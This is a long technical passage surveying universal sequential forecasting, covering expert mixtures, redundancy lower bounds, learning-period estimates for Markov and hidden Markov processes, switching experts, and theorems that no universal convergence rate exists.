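For example, suppose the temperatures on ten days, in degrees Celsius above or below normal, are −1.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.0, −0.9, 0.0, 1.1, −0.1, −1.0 and 0.1. They follow a rough four-day cycle, so the temperature on day 11 should be close to 1. The table shows how three kernel experts with equal starting weights forecast it.

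| Window and distance | Outcomes after similar windows | Forecast | Total squared error so far | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, within 0.3 | 0.9, −0.9, 1.1, −1.0 | 0.025 | 8.16 | 12% |
| 2 days, within 0.3 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.000 | 2.70 | 64% |
| 1 day, within 3 | All outcomes from day 2 on | 0.022 | 6.02 | 24% |

The mixture forecasts 0.65. The one-day expert with the short distance finds four days with temperatures close to 0.1, but it doesn't distinguish days when the temperature was rising from days when it was falling, so the outcomes that followed cancel out. The two-day expert does distinguish them, and its weight will keep growing if the cycle continues.

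The forecast depends on the units of measurement. In degrees Fahrenheit, each squared error is 3.24 times as large, which raises the weight of the two-day expert to 96% and the forecast to the equivalent of 0.96 degrees Celsius. The choice of units makes no difference in the limit, but it can matter a great deal on a short series.

### What the mixture guarantees

Biau and colleagues prove that the mixture's average squared error tends to L* with probability 1 on every stationary ergodic process whose outcomes have a finite fourth moment (a finite expected fourth power). The mixture must include every window length and, for each length, arbitrarily fine resolutions. For nearest-neighbor experts, the theorem also requires that, with probability 1, no two past windows are equally far from the current one.

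The proof follows the one for guesses, except that an expert now needs a fine enough resolution as well as a long enough window to come close to L*. The mixture's average loss after n outcomes exceeds that of an expert with starting weight q by at most 2 ln(1/q)/√n plus a penalty that depends on the fourth powers of the experts' errors, and both terms tend to zero as n grows.

The penalty is the reason for both the condition on the fourth moment and the limit on the size of the experts' forecasts. At outcome n, no forecast may exceed n^δ in absolute value, where δ is between 0 and 1/8. The fourth power of a forecast then grows more slowly than √n, which is slow enough for the penalty to vanish.

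Allowing unbounded outcomes makes the bound much weaker. Suppose there are 50 experts with equal starting weights and no error exceeds 1. After 10,000 outcomes, the bound allows an average excess loss of 0.088, or about 880 in total. If the forecaster knows in advance that all outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the methods of Haussler and colleagues keep the total excess below 2, however long the series is.

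*Nonparametric Sequential Prediction for Stationary Processes* (Morvai and Weiss, 2011) shows that a finite variance is enough. This covers, for example, outcomes that have an infinite fourth moment and exceed a large number x with probability proportional to 1/x³. The predictor takes the simpler rule for the backward problem, which needs an enormous amount of data, and adapts it by rounding the outcomes more finely as the pattern grows.

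For absolute error, Morvai and Weiss show that a finite mean is not enough. They construct a process with a finite mean whose outcomes include extremely rare and extremely large ones. Even a forecaster who knows the process, but whose record starts on some particular day, does badly compared with one who has seen the entire past. The average difference between their forecasts exceeds any given bound at some point. A slightly stronger condition is enough, that |X| log |X| has a finite mean when outcomes X with |X| ≤ 1 are counted as zero.

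Nobody can run infinitely many experts. *Sequential Quantile Prediction of Time Series* (Biau and Patra, 2009) uses 350, one for each combination of 14 window lengths and 25 numbers of neighbors. The proof does not cover a finite set, because the best of the 350 may have a long-run loss well above L*.

Their paper also extends the method to quantiles. For example, a call center manager may want a number that the next day's calls will exceed only 10% of the time. The appropriate loss is 0.9 for each call by which the total exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each call by which it falls short. Each expert forecasts the corresponding quantile of the outcomes that followed similar windows. The theorem requires a finite variance, no ties in distance and a technical condition that makes the quantile unique.

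### Why not simply refine the cells?

A single estimate whose cells shrink as the data accumulate would be simpler than a mixture. Statisticians usually require that the cells become arbitrarily small and that their number grow more slowly than the number of outcomes. These conditions suffice when the outcomes are independent or their dependence on the distant past fades fast enough. Györfi and colleagues hoped to extend this result to all stationary ergodic processes but found a counterexample.

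In their process, each outcome lies between 0 and 1 and determines the next one. You get the next outcome by writing the current one in binary, then changing its first 1 to a 0 and any 0s before it to 1s. For example, 0.011... becomes 0.101..., then 0.001..., then 0.110.... If we divide the range into eight equal intervals, the series visits each exactly once every eight steps. With 1,024 equal intervals, it visits each once every 1,024 steps.

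Suppose the record contains between 257 and 512 outcomes. An interval of width 1/1,024 that contains the latest outcome cannot contain any earlier one. The designer of the counterexample starts with ordinary wide cells and makes one such narrow interval a separate cell. If the latest outcome falls in it, the estimate has no past cases and is zero by convention. The designer chooses only intervals in the lower half of the range, and an outcome below 1/2 is always followed by one of at least 1/2, so the next outcome is at least 1/2.

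The designer moves the narrow interval each time the record grows by one outcome. The interval has covered a quarter of the range by the time the record reaches 512 outcomes, and the designer continues with narrower intervals for longer records. Almost every latest outcome below 1/2 is therefore in the narrow cell for infinitely many record lengths. With probability at least 1/2, the estimate is wrong by at least 1/2 infinitely often, even though the latest outcome is fixed in this backward problem.

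The theorem shows that the two usual conditions are not enough without an assumption about fading dependence, and Györfi and colleagues note that such assumptions are difficult to check. The cells in this example are tailored to the process, so other sequences of shrinking cells might still work.

The mixture avoids the problem because each expert's cells stay fixed. A stationary ergodic series keeps returning to any fixed cell with positive probability, so each expert eventually has enough cases. The mixture shifts weight to a finer expert only after that expert has made better forecasts.

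### Competing with smooth rules

The consistency theorem gives no rate of convergence. Gaillard and Baudin (2014), in *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series*, obtain one by comparing their method with a narrower class of forecasting rules. This class contains every rule that computes a forecast from the last d outcomes and is smooth, meaning that a change in those outcomes changes the forecast by at most L times as much. The outcomes must lie between 0 and 1 but need not follow any probability law.

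The method builds a tree of regions, each containing similar windows, and learns the best constant forecast for each region. When a region of diameter r has received about 1/r² cases, the method splits it in two, so a region of diameter 0.1 splits after about 100 cases. The regions therefore become small where there is a lot of data and stay large elsewhere.

The total regret grows at most like n^((d+1)/(d+2)). To halve the average regret, the forecaster needs 8 times as many outcomes if the rivals use one past outcome, and 128 times as many if they use five. The constants are also large. For squared error with d = 1 and L = 1, the bound on the average regret is still 0.20 after a million outcomes. This guarantees little, because always forecasting 1/2 never loses more than 0.25 per outcome. The bound covers the worst case, in which the windows are spread evenly over their range. If they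 are concentrated in a few places, the tree has fewer regions and the total regret can be close to √n.

Gaillard and Baudin also prove that any forecaster whose average regret vanishes against all such rules, for every d and L, reaches L* on every bounded stationary ergodic process. This is because smooth rules can come arbitrarily close to the loss of the best rule of any kind that uses d outcomes. The result splits the proof into a part about individual sequences, which has explicit rates, and a part about random processes, which has none. Gaillard and Baudin could not find comparable finite-time bounds for kernel or nearest-neighbor experts.

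### Competing with linear rules

A forecaster can learn much faster if it only has to match the best linear rule, whose forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. For Gaussian processes, this restriction doesn't make the best forecast worse, because the best forecast is already linear. Biau and colleagues combine experts that fit the last 1, 2, 3 and more outcomes by least squares, and prove that this mixture reaches L* on every stationary ergodic Gaussian process with mean zero.

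The most widely used linear models are autoregressive moving average (ARMA) models. In an ARMA model, each outcome is a weighted sum of recent outcomes and recent random shocks, plus a new shock. The forecaster never sees the shocks directly. Statisticians usually assume that the shocks are independent and come from one distribution, often a Gaussian, when they estimate the model's parameters.

Anava, Hazan and colleagues (2013) drop these assumptions in *Online Learning for Time Series Prediction*. Their algorithms asymptotically match the best ARMA model in hindsight, even when the shocks depend on one another or an adversary chooses them to some extent.

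Such a result is possible because a forecaster can do almost as well as an ARMA model without estimating the shocks. Suppose each outcome is a times the previous outcome, plus b times the previous shock, plus a new shock. The model's forecast is then equal to

(a + b) × (x₁ − b x₂ + b² x₃ − ...)

where x₁ is the latest outcome, x₂ the one before it, and so on. If b is 0.5, the weight on the twentieth most recent outcome is only about two millionths of the weight on the latest one. A linear rule with a moderate number of past outcomes is therefore nearly as good as the model.

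The number of past outcomes, m, that a linear rule needs to approximate an ARMA model grows only like log n. For bounded data, the regret under squared error against the best linear rule with m weights grows like m log n. The regret against the best ARMA model therefore grows at most like (log n)², far more slowly than the regret against smooth rules.

This argument fails if the effects of past events fade very slowly. In a linear dynamical system, a hidden state changes at each step according to a fixed matrix and an observed input, and the outcome is a linear function of the state. If an input's effect shrinks by a factor of 0.999 at each step, 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps, so a plain linear rule would need thousands of weights. Elad Hazan, Karan Singh and Cyril Zhang proposed spectral filtering for this problem in 2017. A small number of fixed curves, suitably weighted, can closely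 approximate every such pattern of decay, fast or slow. The forecaster uses these curves to summarize the past inputs and only has to learn how to combine the summaries. Its regret relative to linear dynamical systems with a symmetric matrix grows like √n, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound does not get worse when effects fade more slowly or when the hidden state has more dimensions.

These guarantees are useful only to the extent that the best linear rule forecasts well. Suppose each outcome x is followed by 4x(1 − x), starting from a typical number between 0 and 1. Each outcome determines the next exactly, but the outcomes are uncorrelated, so the best linear forecast with a constant term is always 1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.125. A forecaster with no regret against linear rules may do no better. Kernel experts with a window of one outcome soon forecast the series accurately,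 because similar outcomes are followed by similar outcomes.

### Compressing the data at several resolutions

Universal codes need a finite set of symbols. To apply them to real numbers, a forecaster can divide the range of the data into intervals and replace each value with the number of its interval. A pattern may be lost if there are too few intervals or hidden by noise if there are too many. The forecaster can avoid choosing a single number of intervals by using a mixture over several.

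Chirikhin and Ryabko (2019), in *Application of data compression techniques to time series forecasting*, illustrate the basic method on the series 00011100011100011, which should continue with 1, 0. They append each possible pair of symbols to the series, compress the results with two standard programs and give each pair a probability that halves with every extra bit of compressed length.

| Next two symbols | zlib (bits) | ppmd (bits) | Probability from both |
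|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 144 | 120 | 0.004 |
| 0, 1 | 144 | 120 | 0.004 |
| 1, 0 | 128 | 112 | 0.988 |
| 1, 1 | 136 | 120 | 0.004 |

The ppmd program almost entirely determines the result because its files are shorter. All file lengths are multiples of 8 bits, so when two files from the same program differ in length, the corresponding probabilities differ by a factor of at least 256. Forecasts from ordinary compression programs can therefore be far more confident than the data justify.

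A coarse version of a series usually compresses better because it contains less information, so the compressed lengths must be corrected before resolutions are compared. Suppose 100 values take 60 bits with two intervals and 240 bits with eight. Each wide interval contains four narrow ones, so specifying the narrow interval takes 2 more bits per value, or 200 bits in total. This brings the coarse version to 260 bits. The fine version is 20 bits shorter, so it gets about a million times as much weight if the starting weights are equal.

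Boris Ryabko proves that, for a mixture over all resolutions built from any universal code, the average excess log loss over a forecaster who knows the densities tends to zero with probability 1. The process must be stationary and ergodic and have probability densities with a finite entropy rate. At any fixed resolution some excess may remain, but it shrinks as the intervals become narrower. The mixture's starting weights add only a constant to the total loss. As with the kernel experts, the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

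The main practical difficulty is the number of possible continuations. With 16 intervals, forecasting the next four values requires compressing 65,536 different series. In *Compression-Based Methods of Time Series Forecasting*, Chirikhin and Ryabko (2021) reduce this number by splitting the data into two series, one of odd-numbered and one of even-numbered values, and forecasting two steps of each. This takes only 512 compressions, but the forecasts are less accurate because each series leaves out every other value of the original data.

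## How long is the learning period when the family is limited?

Several guarantees for stationary processes come with no rate of convergence. But when the possible processes differ only in a fixed number of unknown parameters, we can estimate how long the learning period will be. It depends mainly on the number of parameters, which in a Markov model grows exponentially with the order.

### What each parameter costs

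In 1984, Jorma Rissanen proved a lower bound on any forecaster's redundancy over n outcomes from a smooth family with d free parameters. For any fraction below 1, such as 0.99, the redundancy is at least that fraction of (d/2) log₂ n bits, except on a set of parameter values whose volume shrinks to zero as n grows. For a million tosses of a coin of unknown bias, d is 1 and (d/2) log₂ n is about 10 bits.

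The ½ log₂ n term is the sum of small losses on each toss. After t tosses, the observed frequency of heads typically differs from the coin's bias p by about √(p(1 − p)/t). The excess log loss of a forecast is roughly proportional to the square of its error, and for an error of this size it is about 0.72/t bits, whatever the bias. Adding up 0.72/t over n tosses gives about ½ log₂ n bits. Each further parameter adds a similar sum.

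The theorem needs its exception because a forecaster can be lucky. Someone who always gives heads a probability of 0.3 has no redundancy on a coin with that bias. But a forecaster cannot favor many biases at once. A million tosses are enough to distinguish roughly 1,000 biases. To keep the redundancy on one of them to 5 bits, half the usual amount, a mixture must give that bias a weight of about 1/32. The weights sum to 1, so at most about 32 of the 1,000 biases can get that much weight.

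Merhav and Feder describe a generalization to almost any family, in which the family's capacity replaces (d/2) log₂ n. The capacity is a worst-case figure, but no forecaster can stay far below it on more than a small share of the family, if we count processes by the weights that achieve the capacity.

### Waiting times

A binary process of Markov order k has one parameter for each of its 2ᵏ contexts. For a context that has occurred r times, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bound on the total excess is ½ log₂ r + 1 bits. This guarantees an average excess of at most 0.01 bits per outcome once r reaches 556.

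If all contexts are equally common, the series must have 556 × 2ᵏ outcomes. The table gives the waiting times for this level of average excess loss and two others.

| Order | Outcomes for 0.1 bits | Outcomes for 0.01 bits | Outcomes for 0.001 bits | Daily data for 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 556 | 7,430 | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 72 | 1,112 | 14,860 | 3 years |
| 5 | 1,152 | 17,792 | 237,760 | 49 years |
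| 10 | 36,864 | 569,344 | 7.6 million | 1,559 years |
| 20 | 38 million | 583 million | 7.8 billion | 1.6 million years |

With one observation per second instead of one per day, order 10 takes less than a week and order 20 about 18 years.

These figures come from an upper bound, but the true waiting times are not much shorter. Merhav and Feder cite a more precise formula by Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron, under which the expected redundancy of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is about ½ log₂ r − 0.4 bits for coins that are not almost certain to land one way. This lowers the requirement from 556 observations per context to about 390, so order 10 still takes about 1,100 years of daily data. By Rissanen's theorem, no other method can do much better for most processes of that order.

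More possible outcomes make the learning period longer. With ten outcomes instead of two, each context has nine free probabilities, and the same formula gives about 3,900 observations per context. There are 1,000 contexts of length 3, so order 3 takes about 3.9 million observations.

The bound on the average excess is largest when the contexts are equally common. With two contexts and 1,112 outcomes, it is 0.0100 bits if the contexts occur equally often and 0.0093 bits if one occurs 1,012 times and the other 100 times. In the second case, though, the bound for the outcomes that followed the rare context is 0.043 bits. A forecaster who cares most about rare situations, such as floods or market crashes, may have to wait much longer than the average suggests.

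The learning period is far shorter if a few contexts are enough and the method can find them. The process that counts 0s up to ten needs only eleven contexts, so the bound for context tree weighting falls to 0.01 bits after about 8,300 outcomes. That is 23 years of daily data, compared with 1,559 years for a fixed context length of 10.

All these bounds compare the forecaster with the best forecaster of the stated order. If the true process has a higher order, or no finite order, the bounds don't show how good that best forecaster is. Ryabko notes more generally that researchers typically prove fast convergence under a model's assumptions, and that it may fail when those assumptions are false.

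### Total, average and next-forecast error

Discussions of the learning period often confuse three quantities: the total excess loss, the average excess loss and the expected excess loss of the next forecast. The last matters most to someone who has a long record and only wants to know what comes next. For the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule and a coin that isn't almost certain to land one way, the three quantities are approximately as follows, in bits.

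| Tosses so far | Total excess | Average excess | Expected excess of the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.029 | 0.0072 |
| 10,000 | 6.2 | 0.00062 | 0.000072 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.6 | 0.0000096 | 0.00000072 |

The average is higher than the error of the next forecast because it includes the poor forecasts at the start. The expected excess of the next forecast falls to 0.01 bits after about 72 tosses, but the average takes about 390.

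For stationary Markov processes, a bound on the total excess loss also gives a bound for the next forecast. Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, apply a forecasting rule to the latest outcome, the latest two, the latest three and so on, and average the resulting forecasts. Because the process is stationary, the forecast from the latest t outcomes has the same expected excess loss as the rule's forecast after the first t outcomes. The log loss of the averaged forecast is at most the average of the individual losses, so its expected excess is at most about the redundancy divided by n. For example, a redundancy of 80 bits over 10,000 outcomes gives an expected excess of at most about 0.008 bits for the next forecast.

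For coins, the next forecast is better than the average by a factor that grows like log n. Han and colleagues show that this advantage can disappear when outcomes depend on the past. They study chains of Markov order 1 with a possible outcomes, or states, and look for the smallest error of the next forecast that any method can guarantee. Apart from constant factors, it is:

- 1/n for independent tosses of a coin
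- (log log n)/n for two states, as Moein Falahatgar and colleagues showed in 2016
- (a²/n) log(n/a²) for three or more states, provided that a is not too large compared with √n

The case of three states shows where the extra logarithm comes from. Suppose a chain leaves state 1 with probability 2/n at each step and switches between states 2 and 3 with an unknown probability p. With a probability of about 15%, the chain starts in state 1, leaves it once during the n steps and never returns. Only the steps after it leaves provide information about p, and their number is about equally likely to be anything up to n. The forecaster's error is roughly 1 divided by this number, so it averages about (ln n)/n. For n = 1,000, this average is about 0.0075, while a forecaster who could use all 1,000 steps would have an error of about 0.001.

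This chain is hard to predict only at a particular length n, because its chance of leaving state 1 depends on n. The sum of the smallest guaranteed errors at each step from 1 to n grows like (log n)², although the redundancy grows only like log n. The chain that makes the next forecast hardest after 1,000 outcomes differs from the one that makes it hardest after a million, and no single chain is that hard at every step.

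Markov chains are easier to predict when the influence of past states fades quickly. The spectral gap measures how quickly it fades, from 0 for a chain that never moves to 1 for independent outcomes. If the number of states is fixed and the gap stays above some positive level, applying Laplace's rule to each state separately reduces the error of the next forecast to order 1/n after n observations. Some slow chains are also easy to predict, such as one that never moves, even though its record contains no information about the states it has not visited.

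### Processes with unlimited memory

A process can depend on the entire past and still have few parameters. In a general hidden Markov process, each hidden state has its own probabilities for the outcomes instead of a single fixed label. Such a process has h(h − 1) + h(a − 1) parameters, where h is the number of hidden states and a is the number of possible outcomes. Morvai and Weiss's odd-and-even process, for example, needs only three hidden states.

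Han, Jiang and Wu (2024) show in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* that the unlimited memory of hidden Markov processes adds little to the learning period. For fixed numbers of hidden states and possible outcomes, the smallest guaranteed error of the next forecast after n observations is of the order of (log n)/n, the same as for a Markov chain with three states. The best earlier result, even for the smallest hidden Markov processes, was of the order of 1/log n. Ignoring constants, the error after a million observations is 0.000014 under the new result and 0.07 under the earlier one.

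Their method averages forecasts from windows of every length, as for Markov chains. A short window misses some information from the distant past, so the bound has a second term for this loss. The term is small because the past affects the future only through the current hidden state. With h hidden states, the past carries at most log₂ h bits of information about the future, and the combined loss over all window lengths cannot exceed this amount.

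The optimal method's running time is n raised to a power that grows with h² + ha, so it is practical only for very small models. Han and colleagues also give a fast method based on short contexts, but its error falls only like 1/log n. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can bring the error to zero when the number of possible outcomes grows like a power of n and there are enough hidden states.

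A renewal process is a series of 0s and 1s in which the gaps between 1s are independent and follow one unknown distribution. For example, a 1 could mark each day on which a driver has an accident. The process has infinitely many parameters, because every possible gap length has its own probability. After n observations, the smallest guaranteed error of the next forecast is of the order of 1/√n, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. The rough reason is that a record can contain only a limited number of different gap lengths. One gap of each length from 1 to 140 days takes up 9,870 days, so a record of 10,000 days has at most about 140 different gap lengths. The number of probabilities worth learning therefore grows roughly like √n.

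A natural method is to find what fraction of past gaps at least as long as the current one ended at that point. If 40 gaps lasted more than ten days and four of those ended on day 11, the forecast for day 11 would be 10%. Han and colleagues could not prove that this method achieves the best rate, and their own optimal method is too slow to use.

### How much does a short window lose?

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) studies how far back a forecaster needs to look. It measures a process by I, the number of bits of information that the past contains about the entire future. A forecaster who knows the process but sees only the last m outcomes has an average log loss at most I/m higher than one who sees the whole past.

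We can see why by splitting the series into blocks of m outcomes. Whenever knowing the distant past would have improved a forecast, the outcome reveals some information about that past, which later forecasts in the block can use. This information totals at most I bits per block, or I/m bits per outcome.

For a hidden Markov process with h hidden states, I is at most log₂ h. With 1,000 hidden states, this is about 10 bits, so a window of 100 outcomes keeps the average excess below 0.1 bits. This holds even if the process's dependence on its past never fades. For example, if a process repeats one random string of 1,000 bits forever, the last 20 outcomes are nearly always enough to tell where in the string it is.

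In general, the window cannot be much shorter. Suppose a process produces 90 random bits, repeats the first ten of them, and then starts again with new random bits. Each repeated bit is a copy of the one 90 places earlier, so a forecaster with a window of 89 outcomes can only guess it. This adds 10 bits of loss per 100 outcomes, or 0.1 bits per outcome on average. The bound I/m equals 0.1 bits at a window of 100. This limit holds for any forecaster, regardless of its computing power.

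The result is less encouraging when the probabilities have to be learned from data. A series with a possible outcomes has aᵐ possible windows of length m. Sharan and colleagues show that, for hidden Markov processes, a record whose length is some fixed power of aᵐ is enough. For a binary series and a window of 100, aᵐ is about 10³⁰. A hidden Markov process with 1,000 hidden states and binary outcomes has a million parameters, so tens of millions of outcomes should contain about enough information to reach the same average excess of 0.1 bits. Counting past windows may therefore take far more data than the parameters alone would require.

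Short windows also do well partly because their rare failures have little effect on the average loss. Sharan and colleagues point out that a forecaster can have a low average loss on a text while mispredicting the few words that depend on something many pages earlier. They suggest that researchers who care about such dependencies should measure something other than the average.

### Could a faster method need less data?

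Sharan and colleagues argue that no practical method can predict every hidden Markov process well with less data than this. Their argument depends on unproved assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

They construct a process that works in rounds. In each round, it produces a string of random symbols from a large alphabet. Each symbol has a fixed hidden value of 0 or 1. The process then produces several bits, each of which depends on whether a certain group of the hidden values in that round has an odd or even sum. In a fixed share of rounds, it replaces these bits with random ones. A forecaster who knew the hidden values could predict most of the final bits, but any other forecaster could only guess. Each round needs several final bits because, with only one, a forecaster who always guessed would lose very little on average.

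Learning the hidden values amounts to solving a large system of equations, some of which are wrong. For large alphabets, the argument relies on a conjecture by Vitaly Feldman and colleagues about how many equations a fast algorithm needs to detect that such a system has a hidden solution. In the best-known case, noisy k-XOR, each equation gives the parity of k out of v unknown bits, and the conjectured minimum is about v^(k/2). With 1,000 unknown bits and four in each equation, that is about a million equations, although a few thousand contain enough information. For small alphabets, the argument relies on a related problem called parity with noise, in which each equation can involve any number of unknown bits.

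Assumptions of this kind have become less secure. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. This hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time. Many other hardness results depended on it, but the arguments of Sharan and colleagues did not. Parity with noise already had an algorithm slightly faster than exponential, with a running time of about 2^(v/log v), and their lower bound allows for it.

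The assumptions they do use had not been refuted by late 2026. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, reviews the fast algorithms that need fewer than v^(k/2) equations. They all require the share of wrong equations to shrink towards zero as v grows, but in the process above that share stays fixed. *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off* (2026) reports no polynomial-time algorithm below the threshold for even k of 4 or more. In November 2026, after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) still used a version of the noisy k-XOR assumption to build an encryption scheme.

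These assumptions are unproven, however. Much of the evidence for them concerns the sum-of-squares method, a powerful general technique that provably needs about v^(k/2) equations to certify that a random system has no good solution. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that this does not rule out other fast algorithms. Yu (2026), in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, points to algorithms that work with fewer equations but take more than polynomial time. Bangachev warns that the sum-of-squares results are a poor guide to detecting a hidden solution when few equations are wrong, because simple elimination methods then need fewer equations.

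For parity with noise, Kothari and Lin (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, found another case in which an algorithm is faster than the sum-of-squares method can be. Their algorithm takes time about 2^(v/log v) to certify that a random system has no good solution. Known algorithms could already find a hidden solution in the same time, so the result doesn't weaken the lower bound for forecasting.

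Even if the assumptions are true, the lower bounds apply to processes designed to be difficult to predict. Parities are extremely sensitive to noise because changing one hidden value changes the parity. Sharan and colleagues suggest that series whose predictability survives small random errors might need much less data, but they do not prove it.

### When the process changes

The waiting times above assume that the process doesn't change. If it does, a plain mixture can be very slow to react. Consider again forecaster A, who always gives the outcome 1 a probability of 3/4, and forecaster B, who always gives it 1/4. After a hundred 1s in a row, it takes a hundred 0s to make their weights equal again.

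Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, published in 1998, solves this problem with a small change. After the usual update, the method takes a share α of each forecaster's weight and divides it equally among the others, which keeps every weight from falling close to zero. With α = 0.01 in the example, B has more than half the weight after only four 0s.

Under log loss, this is the same as a mixture over all possible sequences of forecasters, including those that switch often. With K forecasters, a sequence that switches s times in n outcomes has a starting weight of

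(1/K) × (α/(K − 1))ˢ × (1 − α)^(n − 1 − s)

By the mixture bound, the regret against this sequence is at most minus the base-2 logarithm of its weight. With the best choice of α, which is s/(n − 1), this is approximately

log₂ K + s × (log₂(K − 1) + log₂(n/s) + 1.44)

Each switch therefore adds two terms to the bound, one for which forecaster comes next and one for when the switch happens. With ten forecasters and 10,000 outcomes, the bound is 3.3 bits without switches and about 149 bits with ten switches, or 15 bits per switch. With a hundred switches, it is about 1,130 bits, or 0.11 bits per outcome. If switches continue at a constant rate, the bound on the average excess does not approach zero as the series gets longer.

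The user also has to choose α without knowing the number of switches. With α = 0.01 and only ten switches, the bound rises from 149 to 246 bits. If we count mistakes instead of bits, the same approach with exponential weights has a bound of about 719 extra mistakes in 10,000 outcomes with ten switches, compared with 107 with none.

The fixed-share method can react quickly because one of its forecasters is already suited to the new conditions. If none of them fits the new probabilities, learning has to start again. Suppose a binary process changes every ten years and the forecaster has daily data. At 556 observations per context, a process of order 2 takes about six years to learn to within 0.01 bits, which leaves four years before the next change. A process of order 3 takes twelve years, so it changes before the learning period ends.

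## Is there any bound on the learning period when almost nothing is known?

For a limited family of processes, we can estimate the learning period by counting parameters. We can't do this if the forecaster knows only that the process is stationary and ergodic, because there are no parameters to count. Shields (1993) proved in *Universal redundancy rates do not exist* that no rate of convergence holds for every stationary ergodic process.

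### No rate covers every process

For any forecaster and any function ρ(n) that grows more slowly than n, there is a stationary ergodic process on which the forecaster's redundancy exceeds ρ(n) bits for infinitely many n. Even very lenient limits fail, such as an average excess of 1/log₂ log₂ n bits per outcome, which is 0.23 bits after a million outcomes and still 0.12 bits after 10¹⁰⁰. Giving each process its own constant factor doesn't help, because for any ρ(n), another function outgrows every constant multiple of it and still grows more slowly than n, and the theorem applies to that function too.

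A process built in layers shows why. Layer 1 supplies every second outcome, layer 2 supplies every second one of those remaining, and so on, so layer j supplies a fraction 1/2ʲ of the outcomes. The designer of the process picks a string of bits for each layer by tossing a coin, and the layer repeats that string forever. The series starts at a random point in the combined pattern, which makes the process stationary and ergodic.

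1. If the string in layer j has L bits, it first repeats after n = 2ʲL outcomes.
2. Until then, each outcome from layer j is a fresh coin toss to the forecaster, and these outcomes cost about L bits in total.
3. Someone who knows the strings can predict this layer after working out where the series started, which costs at most log₂ n bits. The redundancy is therefore at least about L − log₂ n bits, or nearly 1/2ʲ bits per outcome, for all but a tiny share of the possible strings.
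4. The proposed limit on the average excess tends to zero, so it eventually falls well below 1/2ʲ. The designer makes L large enough for n to lie beyond that point, and does the same for every layer.

Suppose the proposed limit is 100/√n bits per outcome. In layer 10, a string of 20 million bits first repeats after about 20.5 billion outcomes. The average excess is then at least about 0.00098 bits, which is above the limit of 0.00070. The excess breaks the limit again in higher layers, at longer and longer record lengths. A universal predictor still succeeds eventually, because it learns one layer after another and the layers it has not yet learned supply a shrinking share of the outcomes.

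Like Shields's original examples, this process has an entropy rate of zero. In *Universal Redundancy Rates for the Class of B-Processes Do Not Exist* (1995), Shields and Benjamin Weiss showed that the trouble extends beyond such rigid processes to B-processes. These are the processes that a fixed rule can produce from a series of independent outcomes, and they include many standard models, such as Markov chains without a fixed cycle and hidden Markov versions of them. For every proposed rate, some B-process violates it, and that process can have an entropy rate as close as we like to that of fair coin tosses. Shields and Weiss conclude that finding a rate for a smaller class requires analyzing that class directly.

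### Guarantees with and without a date

The guarantee for all stationary processes sets no common bound on the learning period, because its length depends on the process. With a common bound, there would be one number of outcomes after which the average redundancy stays below, for example, 0.01 bits for every process. Without that number, a forecaster knows that the learning period will end but can't plan around when. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008) calls a guarantee without a common bound "feeble" universality instead of weak universality.

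In 1978, John Kieffer established when even a guarantee with no bound on the learning period is possible. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) states his condition as the existence of one fixed forecast Q for a single outcome whose expected excess log loss is finite for every process in the class. If the number of possible outcomes is a finite number *a*, equal probabilities meet this condition because their excess is never more than log₂ *a* bits. Universal predictors therefore exist for all stationary processes with finitely many outcomes.

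If the outcome can be any positive integer, the condition fails even for independent draws from one unknown distribution. Any Q must give tiny probabilities to some integers, so an opponent can choose integers m₁, m₂, m₃, ... to which Q gives probabilities of at most 2 to the power −i², and then draw each mᵢ with probability 0.61/i². Someone who knows this distribution loses about 2.4 bits per outcome on average. Under Q, each mᵢ adds at least 0.61 bits to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. No forecaster can guarantee a small excess log loss in such cases, although Morvai and colleagues point out that a forecaster's probabilities can still converge to the true ones.

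A little knowledge about large outcomes is enough to bound the learning period. Suppose the draws are independent and the probability of the integer k is at most some known constant times 1/2ᵏ. *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* shows that the smallest guaranteed redundancy then grows like ¼(log₂ n)², or about 99 bits for a million outcomes. It grows this slowly because only about log₂ n different integers are likely to appear, and each adds at most about ½ log₂ n bits to the redundancy.

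### Can the record show that learning is over?

In general, a forecaster who does not know in advance when the learning period will end also cannot tell when it has ended, even if the losses have stopped falling.

A binary process can be built from a table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2⁶⁰ strings of 60 bits. At every step, the process looks up its latest 60 outcomes in the table. If the entry is 0, it copies the outcome from 61 places back, and if the entry is 1, it reverses that outcome. It then flips the result with probability 10%. This is a stationary process of Markov order 61. Someone who knows the table loses 0.47 bits per outcome on average.

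Now suppose coin tosses filled the table. Until some string of 60 outcomes recurs, every lookup reads a new entry, so the series behaves exactly like fair coin tosses. The chance of a recurrence is less than one in a million in the first million outcomes and about one in five in the first billion. A forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit per outcome throughout, which is 0.53 bits more than necessary. The forecaster would need more than 10¹⁸ outcomes to see most of the table, which would take over 36 billion years at one per second.

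Any test for the end of the learning period fails on such processes. Suppose a test uses the first million outcomes of a series, and on 95% of coin-toss series it gives the result that the forecaster's average excess is below 0.1 bits. This result is correct for real coin tosses, but averaged over all tables, the test gives it almost exactly as often, and for nearly every table it is wrong. Waiting for more data only changes how large a table must be to make the test fail.

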